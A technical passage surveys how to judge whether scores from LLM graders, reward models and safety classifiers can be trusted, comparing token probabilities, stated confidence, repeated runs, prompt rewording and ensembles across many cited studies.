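The last row, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, replaces the score and is not a trust signal. If the probabilities are right, it has the smallest expected squared error of any grade. *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026) gives an example in The Creativity Byte, a newsletter by a developer of software that scores creativity tests. Experts rated "use a paperclip to remove grout" 2.5 out of 5 for originality. The model's top guess was 2.2, with 2.6 equally likely, and the weighted average was exactly 2.5. Across the test data, weighting raised the correlation with human judges from 0.781 to 0.812. *Know When to Trust*, the preprint behind the method, uses more than 20,000 responses to one kind of creativity task.

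Top probability, margin and entropy don't depend on the order of the scores. If the grader put 0.5 on "1", 0.4 on "5" and 0.1 on "3", all three signals would have the same values as before, although most of the probability would now be split between the worst grade and the best. The weighted score would be 2.8, close to "3", which has a probability of only 0.1. The standard deviation of the score distribution does depend on the order, and would rise from 0.87 to 1.89.

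If a grade one level off still counts as right, the confidence in the original "3" should be the total probability of "2", "3" and "4", which is 0.9. For the memo grader, the confidence should be the total probability of all grades within 10 points of the one returned. On a fine scale, the top probability may be low only because neighbouring grades share the probability. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, built a grader on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for essays marked on scales as long as 0 to 20, and treated a grade as doubtful if its confidence was below 0.2. That threshold would never flag a grade when there are only two possible labels, because the top probability is then always at least 0.5.

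Energy carries information that the probabilities lack. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by 5. Energy can help identify unfamiliar documents if familiar ones produce larger logits, and so lower energy. But the standard training loss, $-\ln p_y$ for the correct score $y$, also stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount, so it doesn't tie the overall level of the logits to familiarity. A developer therefore has to test whether energy works for a given model. Computing energy also requires the logits, and many commercial services return only probabilities or neither.

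### Reading the rating tokens

A language model that grades by writing assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position, rather than having a separate output for each score. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the common method for safety classifiers, which applies softmax to only the logits of the label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", at the position where the verdict belongs. The same method works for the tokens "1" to "5". In some models, a grade such as 81 takes two tokens, so its probability is the probability of "8" multiplied by the probability of "1" given "8".

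Limiting softmax to the valid labels can hide the fact that the model gave those labels little probability. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.05, "4" 0.04 and "1" 0.01, and the other 0.90 goes to words that might begin "This is not an essay". Rescaling turns the three label probabilities into 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same as in the example above. The total probability on valid labels, here 0.10, is therefore worth recording as well. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) keep this information in their confidence value by adding up the probabilities of all spellings of the chosen verdict, such as "yes" and "Yes", without rescaling.

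It also matters where one reads the probability. If a model writes a justification first and it ends "so the essay meets level 3", the token "3" will have a probability near 1 however doubtful the reasoning was. Reading the probability before the justification avoids this, but the confidence may then be for a different judgement from the model's final one. Cong and colleagues had this second problem in their study of short answers, because they took the grade from an ordinary run of the model but computed the confidence by attaching each label directly to the prompt, with no reasoning in between.

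### Confidence stated by the model

One can also ask the model to write down its confidence, and often this is the only option. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that Anthropic's interface does not provide token probabilities and that OpenAI's does not provide them for reasoning models. Burleigh's prompt asked for a short justification, then the verdict, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct.

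Stated confidence tends to be high. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on deciding whether a student's answer met a rubric item. Of all the stated and token-based confidence values combined, 86 percent were above 0.8, but the models were right only about three quarters of the time.

Nobody has established why models rarely state low confidence, but there are plausible causes. The model generates its confidence number as text, and people rarely follow a firm verdict with "confidence: 40 percent", so a model trained on human writing has few examples to imitate. A low number would also fit badly after a justification of the verdict. And unless developers train specifically for calibration, training doesn't penalize the model for a wrong number.

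Burleigh's results are a partial counterexample. Three small commercial models, whose sizes are not public, made 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown understanding in math conversations. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 was underconfident by 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5.4-nano by 6.3, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was overconfident by 9.7. But all three were right about 90 percent of the time, and high confidence looks well calibrated on an easy test, as Radharapu and colleagues found on RewardBench. What looks like a habit of overstating confidence may partly be a failure to lower it when the task gets harder.

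### How well these values find wrong grades

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report AUROC for both kinds of confidence, averaged over three smaller models (4, 8 and 20 billion parameters) and four larger ones (70 to 120 billion).

| Student answers | Smaller models, token probability | Smaller models, stated | Larger models, token probability | Larger models, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, chemistry | 0.565 | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
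| Short, science | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.657 | 0.639 |
| Short, electronics | 0.557 | 0.570 | 0.618 | 0.635 |

The smaller models' values are not much better than guessing. A school that used stated confidence to choose which chemistry grades to accept, and wanted at most 10 percent errors, could have accepted only about 0.5 percent of them. The graders were right 72 percent of the time, so a perfect ranking would have let it accept 80 percent. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error on all three datasets, for both smaller and larger models, but this advantage is less important than it sounds because rescaling might remove it.

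Cong and colleagues recalibrated each signal on a tenth of their short science answers before comparing them. Label probability still came last, with a Brier score of 0.218 and an ECE of 0.096, against 0.194 and 0.051 for stated confidence. It also had the lowest AUROC. They suggest that the probability of a label token reflects how strongly the model favours writing that label rather than how uncertain the grade is. The mismatch between the judgement they graded and the one they measured could also explain the result.

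Combining signals worked much better. A random forest (a large set of decision trees) took as input the label probability, the stated confidence, the agreement between repeated grades, the length of the answer and an estimate of the answer's ambiguity. When people took over the least confident 40 percent of the answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 70.4 to about 90 percent. But the forest was trained on roughly 450 human labels for answers from the same collection, and a user with new documents may have no such labels.

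Burleigh's AUROCs for stated confidence were far higher, at 0.857 for Haiku, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite used only three distinct values, all close to 100, so its confidence could barely rank the decisions. Better models may explain some of the difference from the other studies, and so may cleaner reference labels, since three experts judged every decision and the majority set the label. On the 213 decisions where the experts disagreed, the AUROCs fell to 0.620, 0.595 and 0.512. Confidence was also lower on decisions that took the experts longer, with a rank correlation of −0.43 for Haiku. Burleigh points out that long conversations might both slow the experts and lower the model's confidence, even if the model detects no real ambiguity.

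Fine-tuned graders can have useful probabilities too. In the system of Xiao and colleagues, a small added layer turned Llama 3's internal representation of an essay into a probability for each grade, so the confidence did not depend on generated text. Agreement with human grades rose with confidence. Experienced teachers also agreed less with the reference grades on the low-confidence essays, which suggests that those essays really were hard to grade. (The trial with teachers used only 50 essays, so few can have been in that group.)

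The evidence so far supports testing these confidence values on one's own task before relying on them. Reported AUROCs for whole test sets ranged from 0.53 to 0.86, and neither model size nor the method of reading confidence predicts AUROC well. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.527 on the chemistry answers, lower than the average for the smaller models.

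### Why strange documents can get high confidence

Those studies tested graders on ordinary student work. A document unlike anything in the training data poses a further problem, because training only requires the model to distinguish between the scores it has seen.

Suppose a grader sorts essays into "pass" and "fail", and all it has learned is to count linking phrases such as "on the other hand". In the training set, failed essays have about two and passed essays about six. The grader might end up with

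$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(n - 4)$$

for an essay with $n$ such phrases. A typical passed essay then gets a confidence of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. A legal memo with twelve linking phrases gets $\sigma(8) = 0.9997$. It is the least familiar document and has the highest confidence, simply because it lies furthest from the boundary between the two labels.

Further training can make this worse. If the formula already puts every training essay on the correct side, changing it to $\sigma(2(n-4))$ lowers the loss further, because typical essays now get 0.98. The memo's confidence also rises, and the loss doesn't penalize this because the memo is not in the training set. But a strange document doesn't always get high confidence. A fee schedule with four linking phrases would get exactly 0.5.

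Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that any function that separates safe from unsafe text in the training set satisfies a safety classifier's usual loss, including one that relies on a few telltale words. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, was right on only 77 percent of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "how to kill a mosquito". In another test, they kept a safe reply fixed and changed the user's prompt from safe to unsafe. The classifiers were supposed to judge the reply, but the share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points.

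Liu and colleagues tested models on almost empty messages. When the user's message was a single space, the probability of "safe" was 99.5 percent from WildGuard, 90.5 percent from Llama Guard 3 and 75.5 percent from the original Llama Guard. "Safe" is presumably the right label for a space, so these are not errors, but they show that a model can be 99.5 percent confident with no content to judge. When the message was just the word "unsafe", which asks for nothing harmful, the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" dropped to 18.2 percent.

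Lek and colleagues propose a different kind of classifier. Their 8-billion-parameter LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The confidence comes from the difference:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\big(\ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})\big).$$

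Every word now affects the result, so it should be harder for one phrase to decide it. In the fixed-reply test, the share labelled unsafe rose by only 6 points. But the formula uses only the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it discards how improbable the text is under both labels, which would identify a strange text. If the log-probabilities are −900 and −910, the text is very improbable under either label, but the confidence is $\sigma(10)$, above 0.9999. Lek and colleagues add a second term to the training loss partly because separating the labels does not control how probable the text is under both, but the confidence still only compares the two labels.

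### Calibration of safety classifiers

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine safety classifiers, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. On one benchmark of user prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90 percent. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on user prompts ranged from 14.4 percent for WildGuard to 28.5 percent for the original Llama Guard.

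Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the text. The team split an existing set of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training) by the chatbot that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2 percent on Qwen's replies and 37.3 percent on Koala's. Some of that spread is probably noise, since the groups seem to have been small, judging by the perfect F1 scores two classifiers got on Qwen's replies. Still, a classifier's calibration on one chatbot's replies is weak evidence about its calibration on another's.

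By September 2026, Lek and colleagues had compared 13 newer classifiers, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75 percent, and a 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had the highest, 25.77 percent. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. Qwen3Guard's ECE fell from 16.6 percent in its smallest version to 13.8 percent in its largest, but ShieldGemma's fell from 19.8 percent at 2 billion parameters to 11.9 percent at 9 billion, then rose to 16.1 percent at 27 billion.

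It is tempting to see progress since 2024 in these numbers. However, the two studies disagree about the same classifiers on the same benchmarks:

| Classifier | Benchmark | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard | XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
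| Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% |

Different prompt templates, bins or selections of test items could be responsible. Whatever the cause, ECEs from the two studies should not be compared. The claim that LLaDA-Guard's training method improves calibration also needs some caution, because LLaDA-Guard has a different underlying model and different training data from the models it was compared with. Lek and colleagues ran the same trained model with an ordinary verdict token instead of reconstruction, but they compared detection accuracy, not calibration.

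ECE can also be high because the classifier and the benchmark apply different policies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 3.2 percent on one set of replies and 26.9 percent on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, and the F1 scores given earlier for its two modes show that strict mode fits that benchmark badly. The classifier may have been rightly confident that a text broke the strict policy when the benchmark's makers were using a looser one.

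Both studies are mainly about calibration, and neither reports how well confidence ranks a classifier's wrong labels below its right ones. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE for most of their classifiers, but it cannot improve that ranking.

### "Unreliable" labels from three sizes of Llama

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model used the abstracts of 816 mostly biomedical papers to label each paper's main contribution as a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li classed the labels as unreliable in 45.8 percent of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model, 9.7 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model and 5.0 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model. Li computed these percentages without using the experts' labels, so they are not measured error rates.

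For each category, Li asked the model separately whether it was the paper's main contribution, and took the probability of "Yes". Dividing the three probabilities by their sum gave $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The reliability score is their distance from an even spread, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{1/3} = \ln 3 - \text{entropy}.$$

$R$ therefore falls as entropy rises. A label counts as unreliable if $R$ is at most 0.36, which roughly means a top probability below 0.75 when the other two categories share the rest equally. "Unreliable" here means that the model's probabilities did not strongly favour one category.

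A label can be correct even when it is unreliable in this sense. The largest model gave "new finding" 0.498 and "technical advance" 0.384 for a paper on simulated predators and prey. The experts had also chosen "new finding", but $R$ was only 0.13. A confident mistake, on the other hand, counts as reliable. The 45.8 percent therefore measures how often the small model was unsure and is not a direct measure of how often it was wrong.

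Dividing by the sum also removes information about how large the probabilities were. If a model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 to all three questions, the spread is even and $R = 0$, although the model may just tend to answer "Yes". If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001, the model has rejected every category, but after division the first gets 0.91 and $R$ is 0.73, which is highly reliable on Li's scale. A paper that fits none of the categories could produce that pattern.

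The larger models' probabilities were more concentrated in this comparison, but the trend was not uniform. Li classed 10 of the 62 "interesting hypothesis" papers as unreliable for the largest model and 8 for the middle one. More concentrated probabilities could reflect better judgement or greater overconfidence, and the reliability score can't distinguish the two. The grading experiments of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues showed signs of both. The larger models' token probabilities were better at ranking errors on all three datasets, but their ECE was higher on two of them, rising from 0.212 to 0.250 on the chemistry answers.

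## Scoring the same document several times

Someone who gives the same memo a score of 60 and then 80 must be wrong at least once. The same check works on a scoring model, and it needs neither reference scores nor access to the model's probabilities. It can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

### How to repeat a score

The simplest method is to run the same prompt several times. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is:

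$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Sampling at $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token, and at $T=0$ the model always picks it. The essay grader from the previous section gave "3" a probability of 0.5, "4" 0.4 and "1" 0.1. The chance that three runs all return the same grade is 19 percent at $T=1$, 27 percent at $T=0.5$ and 100 percent at $T=0$, although the grader's uncertainty about the essay is the same at all three temperatures. A consistency figure therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

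If the grader outputs only a grade, repeated runs at $T=1$ just estimate the probabilities that a single pass gives exactly. Repetition is more useful when a commercial service doesn't return the probabilities, or when the model writes a justification first, because its reasoning may differ between runs. Models without a sampling step, such as the FineWeb-Edu classifier and ordinary reward models, return essentially the same score every time, so getting a spread of scores requires changing the input.

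Rewording the rubric, for example from "Rate how clearly the memo is written" to "How clear is the writing in this memo?", should not affect the result. If a judge compares two answers, swapping their order should not affect the result either.

### Measuring consistency

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the standard deviation of the repeated scores for one document. Three runs give only a rough estimate of it. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate is about half its value.

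Exact agreement is the share of documents that get the same score in every run. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for agreement by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two labels, one of which makes up 95 percent of the total. Two random draws then match 90.5 percent of the time, so an agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

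$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between repeated scores of the same document, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between scores drawn at random from the whole collection. Perfect repetition gives 1 and chance gives 0. In the example with two labels, $D_o$ is 0.10 and $D_e$ is 0.095, so alpha is about −0.05. For numbers, disagreement can be the squared difference, which makes alpha roughly

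$$\alpha \approx \frac{\text{variance between documents}}{\text{variance between documents} + \text{variance between runs}}.$$

Alpha therefore depends on the collection as well as the model. Suppose the memo grader's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Alpha is 0.98 if the memos' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.5 if the memos are more alike and that standard deviation is 3, even though the grader is equally consistent in both cases.

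The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

Exact agreement, alpha and the flip rate describe how a model behaves across a whole collection. Deciding whether to trust one score requires a measure for that document, such as the standard deviation of its repeated scores or whether its verdict flipped. A study can report an alpha of 0.95 without testing whether the few unstable scores were the wrong ones.

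### Why repetition misses a steady mistake

Let $y$ be a document's correct score and $S$ the score that the model returns on a random run. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[S]-y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(S)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The variance is visible from repeated scores alone. The bias is not, because calculating it requires $y$.

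Suppose the correct score is 60, and two graders each score the memo three times. For simplicity, we assume each grader could return only the three scores it gave.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74, 75, 76 | 75 | 0.8 | 225 | 0.7 | 225.7 |
| 52, 60, 68 | 60 | 6.5 | 0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The first grader's scores are consistent but 15 points too high. The second grader's scores vary more, but their average is exactly right and each is within the firm's tolerance of 10 points. Choosing the more consistent grader would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

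Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the variance by $k$ but does not change the bias, so it would help the second grader a good deal and the first hardly at all.

Spread can identify wrong scores only if documents with a large bias also tend to have a large variance, which the formula doesn't guarantee. This is plausible when the model switches between two readings of a document across runs, but less so when it has learned a shortcut, such as rewarding polished prose. The shortcut works the same way on every run, so the polished memo that rests on an overruled case could get 88 every time.

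### Stable judges that disagree with people

In September 2026, Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored each of 300 short responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 | 0.40 |
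| Correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average bias, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama's scores were more consistent than the other judge's but less accurate, and its average error was 100 times its average spread. The two judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with human scores, so a panel of different judges may not expose shared mistakes.

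Spread could hardly have worked as a trust signal here, because only 8 of Llama's scores and 23 of Qwen's varied at all. Even if half of each judge's scores were wrong and every unstable score was among them, AUROC would be only 0.53 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen, because nearly all the scores would be tied at zero spread.

The material was narrow, however, because all the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and half were no longer than 77 characters. The average correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.967, far above what is normal for essays. Such close agreement makes it hard to blame the disagreement with the judges on careless rating, but Tiwari does not explain why it was so high. Tiwari also does not give the judges' temperature. If it was 0, the high repetition rates are unsurprising.

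*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), a much larger study, had judges compare pairs of answers at temperature 0. It tested repetition on 17 judges, running each pair three to five times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, at 0.992, but 18.9 percent of its verdicts there changed with the order of the answers. On the harder JudgeBench, its alpha was 0.979 and 36.7 percent of its verdicts changed with the order. Repeated runs did not reveal this bias because a judge that favours one position does so on every run.

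Some steady judges behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, had an alpha of 0.977 on MT-Bench and a flip rate of 3.5 percent. Qwen's alpha was slightly higher, so a user who saw only the two alphas would have slightly preferred Qwen.

For essays, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of the variation in scores repetition can reveal. Twelve judges marked 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. (None of the judges is known to be small. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the scores, though only the author's own records show when.)

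| Source of variation in the scores | Share of variance | Visible when one judge repeats a score |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% | not an error |
| How severe each judge is in general | 16.7% | no |
| How each judge reacts to particular essays and topics | 15.3% | no |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% | yes |

The variance between judges was therefore about four times the variance between runs. The variance between judges still excludes any mistake that all twelve shared.

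Sunkavalli also calculated each judge's dependability, which is how reproducible the average of $k$ runs is:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}.$$

Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80, a common standard, with one run, and the other three needed two. One of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored an average of 189 points below the human reference. The formula has no term for severity, so a judge can be dependable and still far too harsh. Repeated runs cannot correct a judge's average error, but human scores can reduce it. When Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 to 160 points.

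Repeated scores can also share a mistake from an earlier step that was run only once. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) revisits a 2024 study of 252 handwritten physics exams. Software first turned the handwriting and diagrams into text, and then GPT-4, which is not a small model, scored the text ten times. The researchers kept an exam if the standard deviations of its part scores added up to less than 10 points and its total was above one point. This rule kept 212 of the 252 exams, but $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's totals that a straight-line fit to the human totals explains, rose only from 0.459 to 0.491. If the transcription had lost part of a diagram, all ten runs scored the same faulty text and could agree closely on the wrong mark. Repeating the transcription as well would have revealed such errors whenever the second transcription differed from the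 first.

### Why other judges are much less stable

Haldar and Hockenmaier found the opposite problem in October 2025. They called their three judges' ratings almost arbitrary in the worst case, because each judge's ratings varied so much between runs. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.265 over three runs, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.507, and Qwen3-32B had 0.563. Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations.

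| Study | Judge | Temperature | Task | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | 0 | Compare two answers (MT-Bench) | alpha 0.992 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | Compare two answers (MT-Bench) | alpha 0.563 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 | Compare two answers (MT-Bench) | alpha 0.265 |
| Sunkavalli | Twelve larger judges | 0.7 | Score essays from 0 to 1,000 | dependability of 0.80 in one or two runs |

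Small model size can't explain the low values, because the least stable judge has 70 billion parameters. Temperature probably explains much of the gap on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. In Sunkavalli's study, sampling temperature caused 38 to 100 percent of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. The prompt may matter too. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked for an explanation before the verdict, so a different word early in the explanation could lead to a different conclusion. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning.

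Temperature is not the whole explanation, since Sunkavalli's judges were fairly dependable at 0.7. The task and the rating scale also differ. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the quality range, and a change of 40 points between runs is small on a scale of 1,000. When a judge compares two answers of similar quality using only three labels, a slight change can turn "A" into "tie" or "B". The same judge can also be consistent on one criterion and inconsistent on another. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges rated news summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen had high alphas for coherence and very low ones for fluency. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, $D_e$ would be small and even rare disagreements would lower alpha a lot.

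Setting the temperature to 0 would make these judges look reliable without making them more accurate. On a test of whether summaries contained factual errors, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is within the normal variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs (often called self-consistency) raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Such modest gains would be expected if the judges repeated many of their mistakes from run to run.

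### Where instability does predict errors

The best direct evidence for repetition as a trust signal comes from models that answered questions themselves. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 prompts to four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. They took the most common answer as final and measured instability by the entropy of the five answers. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split has 0.50 and a three-to-two split has 0.67. (For grades from 0 to 100 the standard deviation would be better, since entropy ignores how far apart the grades are.)

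Instability detected wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on the model. By type of task, the AUROC was 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, 0.680 on school mathematics and 0.963 on instructions such as "list three colours in a given format". The last figure is misleading because the entropy for those instructions was calculated from whether a program found each output correct, so the signal already contained the results of marking. The other two figures are a better guide, and they are similar to the better results for token probabilities and stated confidence in the previous section.

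Studies of grading also provide some support. Cong and colleagues used agreement between repeated grades as one of several inputs to a random forest that identified wrong short-answer grades. Kortemeyer cites work by Chen and Wan (2025) on written physics explanations, in which variation between runs helped locate problematic grading decisions. Researchers also use consistency as a baseline when they test log-probabilities or error predictors based on a model's internal state.

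Changing the prompt can reveal more than running it again. Suppose a score is the sum of four parts:

$$S = y + b + a_r + e.$$

Here $y$ is the correct score, $b$ is an error that occurs with every wording of the prompt, $a_r$ is an extra error caused by wording $r$, and $e$ is random variation between runs. Repeating one wording shows only the variation in $e$, while using several wordings also shows the variation in $a_r$.

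In the memo example, where the correct score is 60, let $b$ be 5. If the original wording adds another 10 points, repeated runs may give 74, 75 and 76, as before. If two other wordings instead shift the score by −4 and −6, they give about 61 and 59. The spread from 59 to 75 is now a reason to doubt the original score, and averaging the three wordings gives 65, which is much closer to 60. Neither repeating the runs nor varying the wording reveals the remaining error of 5 points, which is $b$.

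Swapping two answers is an especially good test because the order can't change which answer is better. If a judge's verdict flips, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Figures from Norman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how useful this is. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B was right about 64.5 percent of the time and flipped on 36.7 percent of the pairs. At least half of its verdicts on the flipped pairs must have been wrong. If its accuracy was about the same in both orders, no more than about 27 percent of its verdicts on the other pairs were wrong. Flagging the flipped pairs would therefore detect wrong verdicts with an AUROC of at least 0.62. That is not very good, but repetition could have flagged almost nothing, because the repeated verdicts almost always agreed (alpha of 0.979).

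Adding an answer option can also help show whether a model is guessing. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asked four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without the option "I don't know". Answers tended to stay the same when a model had the relevant knowledge and became unstable when it was uncertain. Using this method to decide when a model should abstain improved a combined measure of risk by 10.81 percent, the best result in the paper's comparison. On fine-tuned models the improvement was still 8 percent, while entropy-based methods got worse. The models were answering questions, not grading documents, but a grader could have a similar option, such as "this document can't be graded by this rubric".

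All these changes can produce instability that has little to do with the document. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared chatbot answers in seven languages. After the answers swapped order, Qwen2.5-7B kept its verdict in only 31.1 percent of cases, Phi-4-mini in 41.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 43.7 percent. But in 35 to 45 percent of cases these small judges failed to give a valid verdict in at least one order, so some of the apparent instability may be trouble with the output format. A user should count invalid outputs separately from changed verdicts.

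Rewording has a similar problem, since it may slightly change the question. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the ranking of judges from lenient to severe stayed much the same for the Portuguese essays (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably for the English ones (0.56). The judges may be sensitive to wording, or the two English rubrics may have asked for slightly different things.

A judge's written reasons usually support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong, so checking for this form of consistency catches few errors. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the reasons that judges had given for wrong verdicts, without the answers being compared. In 87 percent of cases, the readers could tell which wrong verdict the judge had reached. The reasons pointed to the correct verdict in only 2 percent.

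If the developer trained the memo grader with one fixed prompt, any other wording differs from its training data and may shift its scores, even on ordinary school essays. The firm should therefore try the same rewordings on some of those essays first. If the essay scores vary as much as the memo scores, the spread reflects the grader's sensitivity to the prompt and doesn't show that the memos are harder to grade.

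## Disagreement between several scoring models

Scoring an item again with the same model, even with reworded prompts, cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. A different model may not make the same error. If the memo grader always gives 88 to the polished memo that rests on an overruled case, and a different grader gives it 45, at least one of them is wrong by more than 10 points. The models in an ensemble are called its members. The usual trust signal is the standard deviation of the members' scores.

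### Where the members come from

The most direct method is to train the same kind of model several times, each with a different random start and perhaps a different random sample of the data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The data and settings were identical, yet the ten models gave widely varying rewards to one short answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be meaningless, because two reward models can produce the same comparison for every pair of answers even when one model's rewards are all 5 points higher. *RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

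Ten full models take ten times as much computation as one. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that use less computation, each built on a single language network.

Several output heads can share one large network. The large network turns a document into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding, and each head is a small network that turns $z$ into a score. One study used 20 heads and left the large network unchanged.

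Low-rank adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a network's layers. Eight adapters make an ensemble of eight members, which can differ in both how they process the text and how they score the result.

Dropout switches off a random part of a network during training. If it stays on during scoring, each random pattern gives a slightly different score and counts as a member of the ensemble. The researchers used 20 patterns, applied just before the final layer. Their dropout model had no reward output, so they calculated rewards from how much more probable an answer was under the fine-tuned model than under the original one.

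A Bayesian last layer has no separate members. It uses one linear head, $r = \theta^\top z$, and works out how precisely the training data determine the weights $\theta$. The uncertainty of a reward is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the better and worse answers in training pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. One can think of $u$ as the spread of scores from all the linear heads that fit the training data about equally well.

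Suppose $z$ has only two entries, one for length and one for legal citations. The training pairs often differed in length but hardly ever in citations, so $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty $u$ is 0.1 for a text with $z = (1, 0)$ and 1 for a text with $z = (0, 1)$. It is higher for the second text because the training data contain little evidence about citations. But if the network gives a memo almost the same $z$ as an essay, $u$ will be almost the same too. Output heads have the same weakness, because their only input is $z$.

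| Method | What the developer trains | Work needed to score one document |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | Ten full models | Ten passes |
| 20 output heads | 20 small heads | One pass, plus the heads |
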